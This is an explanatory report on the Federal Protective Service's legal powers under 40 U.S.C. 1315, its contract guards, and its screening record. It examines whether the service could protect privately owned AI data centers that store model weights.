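# Federal Protective Service authority and whether it can reach privately owned compute facilities

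## What the Federal Protective Service is and why its reach matters for private compute facilities

The Federal Protective Service (FPS) is the police force of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that guards non-military federal buildings. Its powers come from one section of federal law, 40 U.S.C. 1315 ("section 1315"), which makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for protecting federal property and allows the Secretary to give police powers to department employees. FPS officers share the work with a much larger force of Protective Security Officers (PSOs), guards employed by private security companies under contract to FPS.

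Congress did not write section 1315 with artificial intelligence in mind, but the question of whether it could reach an AI company's premises now arises because compute facilities, the data centers that train or run advanced AI models, may store model weights. Weights are files containing the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a great deal of money, hardware and time, but anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and the owner has no way to take the copy back. That makes weights attractive to foreign intelligence services and competitors. One way to steal them is through physical access to the building, where an intruder or a bribed technician could carry out a storage drive or attach a device to a server.

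Private companies own many of these buildings, and the guards there have only the powers that state law gives them. State law decides, for instance, whether a guard may carry a gun and when a guard may detain someone. Federal criminal law also applies inside, so the FBI can investigate trade secret theft, a federal crime, as readily there as anywhere else. But a private site normally has no federal officer, on site or on call, whose job is to protect it. FPS does that job for civilian federal buildings. An FPS officer at the door would not stop a thief who comes in through the network. Against physical threats, having a federal officer rather than a private guard could matter a good deal, but whether FPS could provide one depends on whether section 1315 covers the building.

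### Size, money and place in the department

FPS has few officers for the number of buildings it covers. *Protection of Federal Property* (2025), a proposed rule the Department of Homeland Security published that January, lists nearly 900 law enforcement officers and over 8,500 properties, or about one officer for every nine or ten properties. Roughly 1.4 million people work in, visit or do business on those properties. Newer counts of the buildings are slightly higher. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, put the number at about 9,000 in March 2025, and an FPS vacancy notice that closed in August 2026 put it at more than 9,000.

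The officer count is harder to update. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview* requested funding for 1,565 full-time-equivalent FPS staff, 15 more than the year before, but that total includes all employees, not only officers. Defense One (2025) reported that DHS had directed hundreds of employees to transfer between its agencies, some of them to FPS. In 2026, FPS was recruiting officers under a fast-track hiring authority and warning applicants that they might spend up to a year on a task force in Washington, D.C. The "nearly 900" figure dates from the start of 2025, so the present number could differ noticeably.

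With so few officers, FPS relies mainly on contract guards to staff entrances, and GAO counted more than 13,000 of them. The Department of Homeland Security reported in the proposed rule that in fiscal year 2022 FPS responded to 17,168 incidents and dealt with more than 1,292 threats and assaults against facilities and their occupants, and its officers made 505 arrests. It also reported that entrance checks stopped more than 189,000 weapons and other prohibited items that year.

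Fees from the government agencies whose facilities FPS protects pay for its entire budget, for which the administration requested $2.03 billion in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). At each building, a Facility Security Committee made up of the federal tenants, the security organization and the agency that owns or leases the space decides which security measures to adopt. Under a December 2024 law that expires after five years, the committee must respond to an FPS recommendation within 90 days and justify any refusal, but it may still refuse. FPS thus works more like a security provider with government customers than like a city police department. A private company is neither a customer nor a committee member, even when it owns the building.

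FPS sits in the Management Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its director serves under the Under Secretary for Management. The administration's April 2026 budget request proposed merging the directorate into the Office of the Secretary, though DHS said the move would not change the directorate's mission. House appropriators kept the directorate separate in their bill and listed FPS under it, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Bill Summary*. The outcome hardly matters for FPS's reach, because Congress gave the powers in section 1315 to the Secretary. The section mentions FPS only once, in a phrase about employees DHS inherited from another agency.

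### From building guards to a homeland security police

The authority was much more modest when it began on 1 June 1948. Congress allowed the head of the Federal Works Agency, which then ran federal buildings, to appoint uniformed guards as special police. The guards had the powers of sheriffs and constables on federal property, where they could enforce laws protecting people and property, prevent breaches of the peace and break up unlawful assemblies. The agency issued the first rules of conduct for visitors in May 1949. That year Congress abolished the agency and gave its functions to the new General Services Administration (GSA), which is still the federal government's main landlord and leasing agent.

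Uniformed guards could keep order in a lobby but were poorly placed to investigate crimes. In September 1961, Congress let GSA appoint non-uniformed special police, who could investigate crimes and arrest without a warrant for felonies committed on the property. The GSA Administrator created FPS in January 1971 through an administrative order rather than a statute, combining uniformed and non-uniformed officers in one service.

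In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved FPS from GSA to the new DHS in the Homeland Security Act of 25 November 2002. The act also rewrote the law governing the service. In 2009 the Secretary moved FPS from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to the National Protection and Programs Directorate, an office concerned with infrastructure. In 2018 Congress turned that directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and authorized the Secretary to place FPS elsewhere. FPS moved to the Management Directorate on 1 October 2019. It had spent a decade in the same organization as the officials who work with private owners of critical infrastructure, but this did not expand its legal authority over private property.

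### What the 2002 Act widened

Older documents cite the special police law as 40 U.S.C. 318. Congress renumbered it as section 1315 in August 2002, as part of a general cleanup of Title 40, and replaced the text three months later. The notes to section 1315, *Law enforcement authority of Secretary of Homeland Security*, include the earlier wording, so readers can compare the two versions.

| | Before the 2002 Act | Since the 2002 Act |
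|---|---|---|
| Property | Buildings and areas the government owned or occupied, and which GSA had under its "charge and control" | Property the government owns, occupies or secures, including that of its agencies and corporations |
| Place of duty | In general, on the property itself | On the property, and outside it "to the extent necessary" to protect it and the people on it |
| Warrantless arrests | For investigators, felonies committed on the property | Any federal offense in the officer's presence, and any federal felony on reasonable grounds |
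| Investigations | Tied to protecting GSA's property | On and off the property, for offenses against it or the people on it |
| State and local law | No provision for agreements to enforce it | Officers may enforce it under agreements with state and local governments |

In explaining the change, the Department of Homeland Security's final rule, *Protection of Federal Property* (2025), emphasizes the second and fourth rows, the power to act and investigate beyond the property line. For a privately owned compute facility, the top row matters at least as much. Congress dropped the condition that GSA control the building and added the word "secured", which it did not define, but it still required a link between the property and the federal government. Officers have wider freedom of movement in order to protect property with that link, so a private building does not come under their protection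 merely because they may lawfully be near it.

In outline, section 1315 now runs as follows:

- **(a)** The Secretary must protect property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures, and the people on it, to the extent that the 2002 Act transferred that task.
- **(b)** The Secretary may designate DHS employees as officers, who then hold a listed set of police powers.
- **(c)** The Secretary, after consulting GSA, may issue regulations, with a fine, up to 30 days in prison or both for breaking them.
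- **(d)** The Secretary may send officers to protect federal property when the agency in charge of it asks, and may use other police forces that consent.
- **(e)** The Secretary may agree with federal agencies and with state and local governments that officers will enforce federal, state and local law alongside those governments' own police.
- **(f)** Officers must follow guidelines that the Secretary and the Attorney General have approved.
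- **(g)** The section takes nothing away from other federal police forces or from GSA's power to make rules for its own property.

Only government bodies can make requests or sign agreements under these subsections. Subsection (d) lets the head of a federal agency request officers, and subsection (e) covers agreements between governments. Neither lets the owner of a private data center apply for protection, even if the owner offers to pay.

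Subsection (c) is the basis for the current rules of conduct, 6 CFR part 139 ("Part 139"). Until recently, FPS relied on GSA's rules, which applied only at GSA property and only to conduct on the property itself. Part 139 covers all federal property under the Secretary's protection, whether or not GSA controls it, and nearby areas to the extent necessary to protect that property and the people on it. The proposal attracted no substantive public comments. DHS had planned for the rules to take effect on 1 January 2026 but moved the date up to 5 November 2025, citing unrest and attacks around federal buildings, particularly ICE offices (Department of Homeland Security, *Protection of Federal Property; Changed Effective Date*, 2025).

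### Exclusive, concurrent and proprietary jurisdiction

The criminal law in force at a particular building is a separate matter from an officer's powers. It depends on how much authority the federal government has acquired over the site, which lawyers call legislative jurisdiction. The Department of Homeland Security distinguished three kinds in the proposed rule.

Under **exclusive jurisdiction**, only the federal government has law enforcement authority over the land, and only federal criminal law applies. Under **concurrent jurisdiction**, the federal and state governments both have authority, and each may prosecute violations of its own laws. Under **proprietary jurisdiction**, the federal government has roughly the same position as any other owner or tenant. The state keeps primary authority, but federal agency regulations and generally applicable federal laws still apply.

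The type of jurisdiction affects which crimes officers can charge. Some federal crimes apply only within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States," which does not include proprietary sites. The general federal assault statute is one of these, so it does not cover a visitor who punches another visitor at a proprietary site. Assaulting a federal employee at work is a separate federal crime that applies anywhere. The Assimilative Crimes Act, which lets federal authorities borrow a state's criminal law where no federal law covers the conduct, also applies only on land under exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction. At a proprietary site, FPS officers can enforce state or local law only under an agreement with the state or local authorities.

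Most GSA facilities appear to be proprietary sites. According to the Department of Homeland Security, fewer than 10 percent are under known exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction. The status of some others may be unsettled, but there would have to be a great many of them for proprietary sites not to be the majority. Most leased buildings are proprietary, and a private data center that rented space to a federal agency very probably would be too. FPS officers protecting that space could enforce general federal law and Part 139 there, while state police would remain primarily responsible for ordinary crime in the building.

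## The police powers in section 1315 and who may hold them

Subsection (b)(2) gives an FPS officer six police powers, listed in clauses (A) to (F). The officer may use them only while "engaged in the performance of official duties", which subsection (b)(1) connects to property that the federal government owns or occupies and to the people on it. Without that condition, some of the powers would look like those of a national police force.

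### The six powers

Clause (A) lets officers enforce federal laws and regulations that protect people and property. The Department of Homeland Security says they mostly enforce Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main collection of federal crimes. If someone on the plaza of a federal building throws a brick at the building, an officer can use 18 U.S.C. 1361, which makes damaging government property a crime, or a lesser charge in Part 139.

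Clause (B) reads "carry firearms" and has no geographic limit of its own, so an officer who leaves a federal building to interview a witness across town can stay armed. The older text, which the U.S. Code reproduces in its notes, mentioned firearms only in the part about GSA's non-uniformed investigators.

Clause (C) lets an officer make an arrest without a warrant for any federal offense the officer sees. If the officer does not see the offense, it must be a felony, and the officer must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed it or is committing it. Courts generally treat "reasonable grounds" as equivalent to probable cause, the constitutional standard for arrests. Trespass under Part 139 is a misdemeanor, so an officer can arrest a visitor for it after watching the visitor walk past a barrier into a closed corridor, but not if the officer only hears about it from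 a receptionist after the visitor has left. If the receptionist reports that the visitor shot at a federal employee, which is a felony, a credible account can justify an arrest.

The felony test does not require harm to federal property. Stealing trade secrets is a federal felony, and model weights that a company keeps secret can probably qualify as trade secrets. Under the wording of clause (C), an officer guarding a federal office inside a data center could arrest a technician if the officer had reasonable grounds to believe the technician had stolen the company's weights. The technician's lawyer would probably argue that the theft did not threaten the federal office, so the officer was no longer performing official duties. That argument would be stronger if the officer had gone looking for the technician than if the technician had run through the lobby where the officer was standing.

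Clause (D) lets officers serve warrants and subpoenas issued under federal authority. If a man emails a bomb threat to a Social Security office, for example, FPS officers can take a federal search warrant to his house once a judge has issued it. The uniformed special police who guarded federal buildings before 2002 had no power to serve civil process, the papers used in civil lawsuits.

Clause (E) lets officers investigate, on and off the property, offenses that someone may have committed against federally owned or occupied property or the people on it. The Department of Homeland Security gives the example of a threat against a government employee, which officers may investigate wherever the person made it. Because the power depends on the target of the crime, it would not cover the theft of model weights from a building with no federal presence, even if the theft seriously harmed national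 security. The FBI would have to investigate that theft.

Clause (F) allows "such other activities for the promotion of homeland security as the Secretary may prescribe". Officers can rely on it only for activities the Secretary has already prescribed. Administering oaths is a likely example, because none of the first five clauses mentions it and the FPS Director included it in a 2020 list of activities that officers from another DHS agency could carry out. Clause (F) has the loosest wording of the six, and a later section covers whether it could reach a private site.

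### Who may hold them

The Secretary may designate only "employees of the Department of Homeland Security". That excludes state and city police and the contract guards at the entrances of federal buildings, and it would exclude a data center company's own security staff. The Secretary may use the services of state and city police if their agencies consent, but the provision allowing this does not give them the powers in (b)(2).

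The Secretary does not have to sign each designation. DHS has delegated the power to designate officers through written orders, first to the Under Secretary for Management and then to the FPS Director. FPS officers are the main holders of the police powers, but according to DHS, a separate delegation also allows the designation of officers in the department's Office of the Chief Security Officer, at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, and in the police department at Mount Weather, an emergency operations site that the Federal Emergency Management Agency runs in Virginia.

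A provision of the 2002 Act, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 1315, also lets the Secretary delegate the protection of specific buildings to another federal agency when a building's protection requires it. The provision does not specify what powers that agency's officers would have. Because the recipient must be a federal agency, the Secretary could not use the provision to give police authority to a company.

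In using their powers, designated officers must follow guidelines that the Secretary and the Attorney General jointly approve under subsection (f), so the Secretary cannot set the terms alone. The guidelines evidently also affect who qualifies, because FPS has told investigators that employees from other parts of DHS must meet the basic requirements of the Attorney General's guidelines before they can serve under section 1315.

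### The 2020 designations

The limits of designation became a practical problem in the summer of 2020, when DHS sent officers from several of its agencies to protect federal buildings during protests, most visibly in Portland, Oregon. FPS had only 944 officers of its own that fiscal year, according to GAO's *DHS Should Strengthen Use of Force Data Collection and Analysis* (2023). In June and July, the FPS Director issued memoranda to bring in personnel from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service.

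The Director worded the memoranda as letters to individual officers. He wrote "I designate you as a law enforcement officer," listed what the officer could do, and required a legal briefing first. He also referred to an attached distribution list, but there was no list, and he did not send the memoranda to particular officers. FPS later explained that events had moved too fast. For earlier assignments, such as guarding the construction of the border wall, it had time to finish the training and draw up a list of names. This time it built its rosters afterward, from records of who had attended the training.

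In November 2020 the DHS Office of Inspector General concluded in an alert, *FPS Did Not Properly Designate DHS Employees Deployed to Protect Federal Properties* (OIG-21-05), that the memoranda had designated nobody. Congress did not define "designate", so the Inspector General used its ordinary meaning, to mark someone out for a particular duty. No one could tell from the memoranda whom the Director had marked out. FPS's own training slides described the powers as available only to officers "nominated by name" on a master list. The delegation to the Director also barred him from passing on the power to designate employees of other DHS agencies, so the staff who compiled the rosters had no authority to choose those officers for him.

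The Inspector General also had doubts about the delegation. Kevin McAleenan had signed the first in a chain of delegations in October 2019 as Acting Secretary, and GAO later concluded that he had not lawfully held that position. If GAO was right, the power to designate may never have reached the FPS Director. One federal district court ruled in August 2020 that McAleenan had served lawfully, while two others concluded in September that he probably had not. Chad Wolf, a later Acting Secretary, had formally ratified some of McAleenan's decisions but not this delegation. The Inspector General took no position on McAleenan's status, but recommended that the department make sure the delegations were valid and that the Director designate people by name.

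The department's lawyers rejected both recommendations. They argued that section 1315 does not require designation by name, that FPS kept a list of everyone who had completed its five-step process, and that it was premature to redo the delegation before a court had ruled on McAleenan's status. Still, the Director began signing individual letters in October 2020 for people who took the training. DHS also approved revised versions of both delegations in October and November 2022, when it had a Senate-confirmed Secretary, so the dispute over McAleenan is unlikely to affect designations made today.

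The DHS Office of Inspector General's reading of section 1315 does not bind a court. The office conceded that the statute prescribes no method of designation and does not stop officials from delegating the power further. Much of its case rested on a restriction that DHS had written for itself and could remove. Its findings about training are harder to dismiss. Investigators identified several people who had gone to Portland with no record of FPS training on section 1315, and some of them used force there. In a 2021 follow-up, which GAO summarized, the Inspector General found that 36 of 222 officers had not completed the required legal briefing.

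The episode also suggests that a Secretary can use designation to multiply the number of officers within months. The department's lawyers said FPS had trained more than 5,700 officers on section 1315, about six times the size of FPS's own force. Designated officers would all still have the same duty, to protect property that the federal government owns or occupies, so a larger force would not bring any new buildings under protection.

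### Part 139 as the working rulebook

Most of what officers deal with day to day is too minor for a felony charge, and Part 139 supplies the lesser offenses. The GSA rules that FPS used before did not cover some conduct by people outside federal property. If two people threw bricks at a federal building and one stood a foot outside the property line, officers could cite only the person inside it. The Department of Homeland Security also pointed to a 1998 case in which a federal court in Colorado held that GSA's rule against disrupting official duties did not cover a defendant who had sent repeated threatening faxes from home.

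For about eleven weeks after Part 139 took effect in November 2025, GSA buildings had two overlapping sets of conduct rules. GSA deleted its own set on 20 January 2026, explaining in a Federal Register notice, *FMR Case 2025-16; Federal Management Regulation; Conduct on Federal Property*, that it wanted DHS to be the single source of the requirements.

DHS then amended its text through *Protection of Federal Property; Technical Amendment* (2026), which took effect on 9 February. The amendment removed references to GSA rules that no longer existed and reworded the section on photography. The new wording makes clear that federal court orders can restrict photography, and that the general permissions apply only where no security rule or order forbids taking pictures. The amendment created no new offenses, and DHS had made no further changes to Part 139 by early June 2026.

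Violations of Part 139 are Class C misdemeanors because they carry at most 30 days in prison, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists the maximum fine as $5,000. Officers can write a citation, much like a traffic ticket, and let the person go. DHS wanted that option partly for crowds, since an officer who has to arrest and detain someone for a small offense is not available for a serious one.

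### The rules that would matter at a data center

Four of Part 139's rules would be especially relevant if the property it covers included all or part of a data center. The table paraphrases these rules from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct on Federal Property* (2025) and adds a hypothetical case for each. A later section examines exactly which property Part 139 covers.

| Rule | What it prohibits | Example at a protected data center |
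|---|---|---|
| 139.35(i) | Trespassing, or entering or staying in areas closed to the public | A visitor slips from the reception area into a server room |
| 139.35(k) | Taking off or landing a drone on the property without express permission | Someone lands a drone on the roof to leave a listening device |
| 139.35(l) | Using a drone to interfere with, damage or endanger the property or people on it | A drone drops an object onto the cooling equipment |
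| 139.35(m) | Tampering with, accessing or damaging a computer, network or industrial control system without authorization | A contractor plugs a device into a server or changes the cooling settings |

The computer rule is the most interesting of these because a data center depends on industrial control systems for power and cooling as well as on its servers. The rule does not specify who must own the machine, but the conduct must affect, threaten or endanger federal property or the people on it, whether it happens on or off the property. If a federal agency rented one suite in a private data center, someone who broke into the company's servers on another floor would probably not violate the rule unless the intrusion also put the federal suite at risk.

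The drone rules have a gap too, because they don't cover a camera drone hovering over the property if it takes off and lands elsewhere and causes no interference or hazard. Part 139 generally lets people photograph the publicly accessible exterior of a federal facility from a public street, unless a security rule or court order forbids it.

The inspection rule may be the most disappointing provision for preventing theft of model weights. Where the federal tenants require screening, security personnel inspect people, bags and vehicles for firearms, explosives, dangerous weapons and their parts, but not for storage drives. The Department of Homeland Security explained that personnel may not carry out these inspections mainly to find contraband or evidence of crimes unrelated to protecting federal property. They may act on unlawful items they come across during a proper search for weapons, but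 a technician leaving with a drive in a coat pocket would not be carrying anything the search is meant to find. The federal tenant or the company would need its own exit controls to catch the drive.

A possible 30-day sentence also would not deter a thief working for a foreign intelligence service. Part 139 would be useful mainly at the start of such a case, because it gives an officer who sees someone enter a closed server room immediate grounds for an arrest. Prosecutors could then bring felony charges such as trade secret theft.

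### When officers may enforce state law

Breaking into a building to steal is burglary under state law, but there is no general federal burglary statute. FPS officers can deal with such an offense in one of two ways, depending mostly on the legislative jurisdiction over the site.

On land under exclusive or concurrent federal jurisdiction, the Assimilative Crimes Act makes burglary under state law a federal offense, which is tried in federal court and carries the punishment set by state law. The arrest powers in clause (C) apply because the burglary is an offense against the United States.

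At proprietary sites, officers need an agreement under subsection (e), usually a memorandum of understanding between the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the state or local government. Without one, according to DHS, officers can call the local police, wait for someone to arrive and ask them to bring the charge. They can also use Part 139, which DHS wrote partly to fill this gap.

An agreement under subsection (e) lets officers enforce more laws, but its purpose must still be to protect property that the federal government owns or occupies. A governor and the Secretary could not use subsection (e) to have FPS police a private data center campus with no federal presence, even if both wanted to.

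### How much force officers may use

Section 1315 contains no standard for the use of force. DHS sets one in a policy that covers all its law enforcement officers. As far as the public record shows, it last amended that policy on 6 February 2023. In February 2026, the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) still relied on that version to defend the use of tear gas and similar devices at the ICE building in Portland. The brief argues one side of a lawsuit, but it quotes the policy directly on the main points.

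Officers may use only force that is "objectively reasonable" given the facts they face at that moment. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), where it said to weigh factors such as how serious the crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether the person is resisting arrest or trying to escape. When feasible, officers must try to identify themselves and give a verbal warning first. They do not have to retreat, wait for an attack or limit themselves to the level of force the other person is using.

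The 2023 amendments tightened the policy. According to GAO, officers may now use force only when no reasonably effective, safe and feasible alternative appears to exist. They must also step in when a colleague uses excessive force, and must provide or request medical help afterward. Their agencies must train them on the use of force at least once a year.

An officer may use deadly force or a chokehold only if the officer reasonably believes that the person poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury to the officer or someone else. In 2023 DHS added an explicit ban on using deadly force against someone who threatens only property or only their own life. Officers also generally may not shoot just to disable a moving vehicle.

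FPS has its own use-of-force policy, which must be consistent with the department's. The government filed it under seal in the Portland case, so outsiders cannot check whether it is stricter than the department's. Evidence of how officers apply the rules is also limited. GAO found that the figures FPS and three other DHS agencies report to the department undercount how often their officers use force.

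Model weights are property under these rules, however valuable they are. An FPS officer with grounds for an arrest could chase a thief running off with a storage drive, and tackle and handcuff the thief if that was reasonable in the circumstances. The officer could not shoot to keep the drive from leaving the building unless the thief posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

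## Contract guards: their powers, their record and the officers behind them

Most people who enter a guarded federal building meet a protective security officer (PSO) rather than an FPS officer. Part 139 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a PSO as a private contractor's guard who provides security services to FPS. Those services include screening people, belongings and vehicles at the entrance, confronting people who seem to have broken the building's rules, and reporting to FPS. The list is open-ended, so FPS can add duties by contract. A guard hired by the landlord or a data center company is not a PSO, even in the same lobby, because that guard does not work under an FPS contract.

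According to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), about 13,000 contract guards (PSOs) work at about 2,500 facilities. The other 6,500 or so facilities that FPS protects have no PSOs. FPS spent almost $1.7 billion on PSOs in fiscal year 2024, about 76 percent of its budget, or an average of about $680,000 per guarded facility.

### Why PSOs have no police powers

PSOs work for security companies rather than DHS, so the Secretary cannot designate them under section 1315(b) to receive the powers in (b)(2), whatever their experience. Graduating from a police academy is one way to meet the recommended hiring standard for armed contract guards, but it does not make them eligible for designation.

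FPS has also barred its guards from using arrest powers they may have from other sources. *Testimony of Stephen Amitay, Esq* (Amitay, 2013), a statement to a Senate committee for the guard companies' trade association, quotes the manual that FPS then issued to guards. Under that manual, guards had no arrest authority while working on an FPS contract, even if another agency had deputized them, and breaking the manual's rules was a breach of contract. FPS has since replaced the manual, but its officials told GAO for the 2025 report that guards may detain people and seize illegal items, while FPS personnel decide whether to issue a citation or make an arrest.

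Some other agencies' contract guards can make arrests. Amitay cited the Department of Energy, whose guards may arrest people for certain crimes under a separate federal statute, and the US Marshals Service, which deputizes the contract guards in federal courthouses. Being privately employed therefore does not in itself prevent guards from having arrest powers, but Congress has not given PSOs similar authority. A later section considers how it could.

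### Where a PSO's authority comes from

The contract matters most from day to day. It determines, among other things, which weapons the guards may carry. Each post also has post orders, written instructions for that door, gate or patrol route.

The fullest public description of the job is the Interagency Security Committee's *Armed Contract Security Officers in Federal Facilities* (2019). The committee, which DHS chairs, develops security standards for civilian federal buildings, though this document is mostly recommendations. It lists 84 tasks, from a 2009 FPS study, that every armed contract guard should be able to perform. These include challenging people who approach restricted areas, ordering troublemakers to leave, patting people down for weapons, patrolling the perimeter and keeping a crime scene intact until police take over.

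Two of the tasks concern theft. Guards should be able to inspect bags at exits as well as entrances, and to stop people from removing government material without permission. Removing federal property without authority is also an offense under Part 139. If a federal agency rented a suite in a data center, the guards' post orders could therefore include an exit check for the agency's storage drives. The company's model weights are not government material, so a PSO would probably need another basis to search for them, such as a condition of entry the company imposed on its staff.

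FPS requires PSOs to hold a license from the state where they work, according to Amitay, and because all PSOs carry guns, it must be an armed guard's license. State requirements vary, but Georgetown Law's *Private Security Forces Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that nearly all states require training for licensed guards, and that states without formal licensing have other rules, such as training for a firearms permit. The Interagency Security Committee recommends at least 64 hours of initial training in weapons and defensive tactics, and a firearms test every six months regardless of what the state requires.

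Part 139 also gives PSOs some federal backing by counting them among the "security personnel" who carry out inspections wherever the federal tenants require screening. Security personnel may turn away or remove anyone who fails to follow security procedures, holds up the inspection or poses a threat. A visitor who has entered the marked screening area cannot stop the inspection partway through. People on federal property must also obey the lawful directions of security personnel, so ignoring a PSO's order to leave can be a federal misdemeanor.

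The PSO cannot arrest the visitor for that misdemeanor, and an FPS officer who arrives later would need a warrant unless the visitor refused again in front of the officer.

The inspection rule allows security personnel to "take other appropriate law enforcement action" against people who do not comply. This most likely means that each type of security personnel may take whatever action is already within its powers, because DHS cannot use a regulation to give PSOs police powers that Congress reserved for designated employees.

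### Detention, arrest and deadly force

Detaining someone means holding them briefly, usually until police arrive, while arresting someone means taking them into custody to answer for a crime. FPS officials told GAO that guards may detain a visitor who brings a prohibited but otherwise legal item, such as pepper spray, and refuses to take it off the property.

State law affects how safely a guard can do this. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety teaches in its *Basic Security Guard Training* that guards may detain suspected offenders but may not arrest anyone unless a law enforcement officer asks them to. In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, licensed armed guards may arrest people who commit crimes on the property they guard. Under the FPS rule that Amitay quoted, a Virginia guard would lose that power on moving from a private data center to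 an FPS post, even with the same employer and license.

It is also unclear when a detention becomes an arrest. A court may consider an hour in handcuffs in a back room an arrest, whatever the guard calls it. Amitay told the Senate committee that people whom PSOs had detained, sometimes in handcuffs, had later sued for false arrest. The old FPS manual told guards to detain people only when "absolutely necessary" and with minimal force, and warned that unreasonable force could lead to a lawsuit. Amitay argued that such instructions could make guards wait until a situation was out of control. His association's members employed most PSOs and had an interest in limiting their liability, but guards do have a reason to hesitate when they could be sued for acting or violate the contract by exceeding their authority.

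Deadly force raises fewer questions about status, because anyone may defend against a lethal attack. The DHS use-of-force policy covers the department's law enforcement officers, which PSOs are not. A PSO who shoots someone has to justify it mainly under the terms of the contract and state self-defense law, which varies. Some states, for example, require people to retreat before using deadly force if they can do so safely. The Interagency Security Committee's standard allows guards to use reasonable and necessary force to repel an attack on themselves or others, but deadly force only if the attack poses a risk of death or serious injury. Like the DHS policy, it does not allow shooting merely to protect property, such as a drive containing model weights.

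### An armed intruder at a loading dock

Suppose a federal agency rents two floors of a privately owned building under proprietary jurisdiction. The lease includes the loading dock, where a PSO is on duty. A man carrying a rifle climbs onto the dock.

The PSO is the only one of the three who can act in the first seconds, and would try to shut the door, order the man to leave and raise the alarm. Part 139 directs federal tenants to report crimes first to the FPS MegaCenter, which takes emergency calls and dispatches officers, and then to local police as appropriate. When a rifle is visible, someone should call 911 within the same minute.

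What each of them may do next depends on the man.

| What the man does | PSO | Local police | FPS officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the order to leave | May keep him out and detain him if safe | May arrest him for a state crime such as trespass | May arrest him for a Part 139 offense the officer sees, or on reasonable grounds for a federal felony |
| Aims the rifle at someone | May shoot in defense of self or others | May shoot under state law and police policy | May shoot under DHS policy |
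| Drops the rifle and surrenders | May handcuff him, secure the rifle and hold him for police | May arrest him on state charges | May arrest him on federal charges |
| Runs away down the street | Normally stays at the post and reports a description | May chase and arrest him | May chase and arrest him for a crime against the federal site or the people there |

Local police would probably be the first to arrive with the power to arrest, because they patrol the city and the state has primary authority over crime at the building. The PSO would hand the man and the rifle over to them, then help keep people away from the scene. An FPS officer would arrive first only if one was already in the building or close by. An officer who arrived later could still investigate the attack as a crime against people on federal property, and federal prosecutors could bring charges even if the state did too. Carrying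 a gun into a federal facility is a federal crime, and a felony if the person intends to use the gun in another crime.

The hardest case for a PSO is a gunman who gets past the dock and disappears into the building. In 2013, Amitay called the FPS instructions for this confusing, while Department of Energy guards were essentially expected to stop the threat. The Interagency Security Committee has since included active shooter response in its recommended training. There is good evidence that PSOs do confront armed attackers. GAO credits them with stopping a 2019 shooting at a federal facility in Dallas, a 2021 shooting at a Social Security facility and a 2022 attempt by an armed man to breach the FBI's Cincinnati office.

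Contract guards' equipment would put them at a disadvantage against a well-armed group. The Interagency Security Committee's equipment list provides for a handgun, a baton, pepper spray and body armor of at least Level IIA, which is designed to stop some handgun rounds but not rifle fire. Agencies may exceed the list, and would need to do so at a site where they expected a serious assault.

### What the covert tests found

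GAO tested PSO screening in 2024 by having investigators try to carry prohibited items into 14 federal facilities, 11 of which it classed as high-risk. In each test, an investigator brought a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, packed among ordinary things such as clothes and an umbrella. The guards missed the item in 13 of the 27 tests, or 48 percent.

GAO chose the facilities for variety rather than at random, so the result does not give a national failure rate. But FPS's own tests make the result much harder to dismiss. GAO analyzed 488 of them from fiscal years 2020 through 2023, and guards had missed the item in about half. In an earlier set of FPS tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards identified the item in only 18 of 53. The two sets may not be comparable, so it is hard to tell how much guards have improved.

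The same guards detected more than 750,000 prohibited items over those four fiscal years. Those detections kept many items such as pepper spray and pocketknives out of federal offices, but the count does not include items that got through. None of the three items in GAO's tests was a gun, which may be easier to recognize on an X-ray screen than a folding tool.

FPS has had trouble learning from its failures. It recorded "human factor" as the cause of failure in more than 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed, including some where the written account pointed to faulty equipment or a poor second search. After missing a mock bomb, some guards took a course on detecting explosives, but others received unrelated training on screening sensitive areas of the body. In August 2023, FPS began requiring its own officials to approve each contractor's plan for correcting a failure. GAO's data end too early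 to show whether that helped.

DHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, three of which concerned better use of test results. In September 2025, Government Executive (2025) reported that the House had voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require FPS to standardize how it collects and analyzes the results, and require contractors to retrain guards who fail.

Replacing contractors with government employees might not solve the problem. Government Executive (2026) reported on newer GAO tests at Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The department has its own police force and relatively few contract guards. At 8 of 16 facilities, investigators got into nonpublic areas, including offices and a room for drawing blood. Medical facilities are harder to close off than most federal offices, so the comparison is rough.

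### Posts with nobody at them

A guard who misses a knife in a bag can still respond if the visitor pulls it out, but sometimes no guard turns up. Social Security Administration officials told GAO that guard shortages had closed offices for several hours or a full day on 510 occasions in three fiscal years. They estimated that posts had gone unguarded for about 15,000 hours. The Internal Revenue Service closed 30 taxpayer assistance centers for a full day, and its managers often learned only weeks later that a post had been empty.

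FPS replied that unstaffed posts account for less than 1 percent of the hours it contracts for. Both accounts can be true, since 13,000 guards working full time would cover about 26 million hours a year, and 1 percent of that is 260,000 hours. These gaps would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but they matter a good deal if they fall repeatedly on small offices with one guard, where a single absence can close the office.

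In 2018, FPS began to deploy the Post Tracking System, software meant to detect such gaps as they happened by confirming remotely that a qualified guard was at each post. When FPS tested the system in April 2022, the software failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks. FPS officials told GAO in January 2025 that they had fixed most of the problems, but gave no documentation. Paper sign-in sheets were still the official record, and FPS could not use the system to identify the guards who had been on duty during GAO's covert tests.

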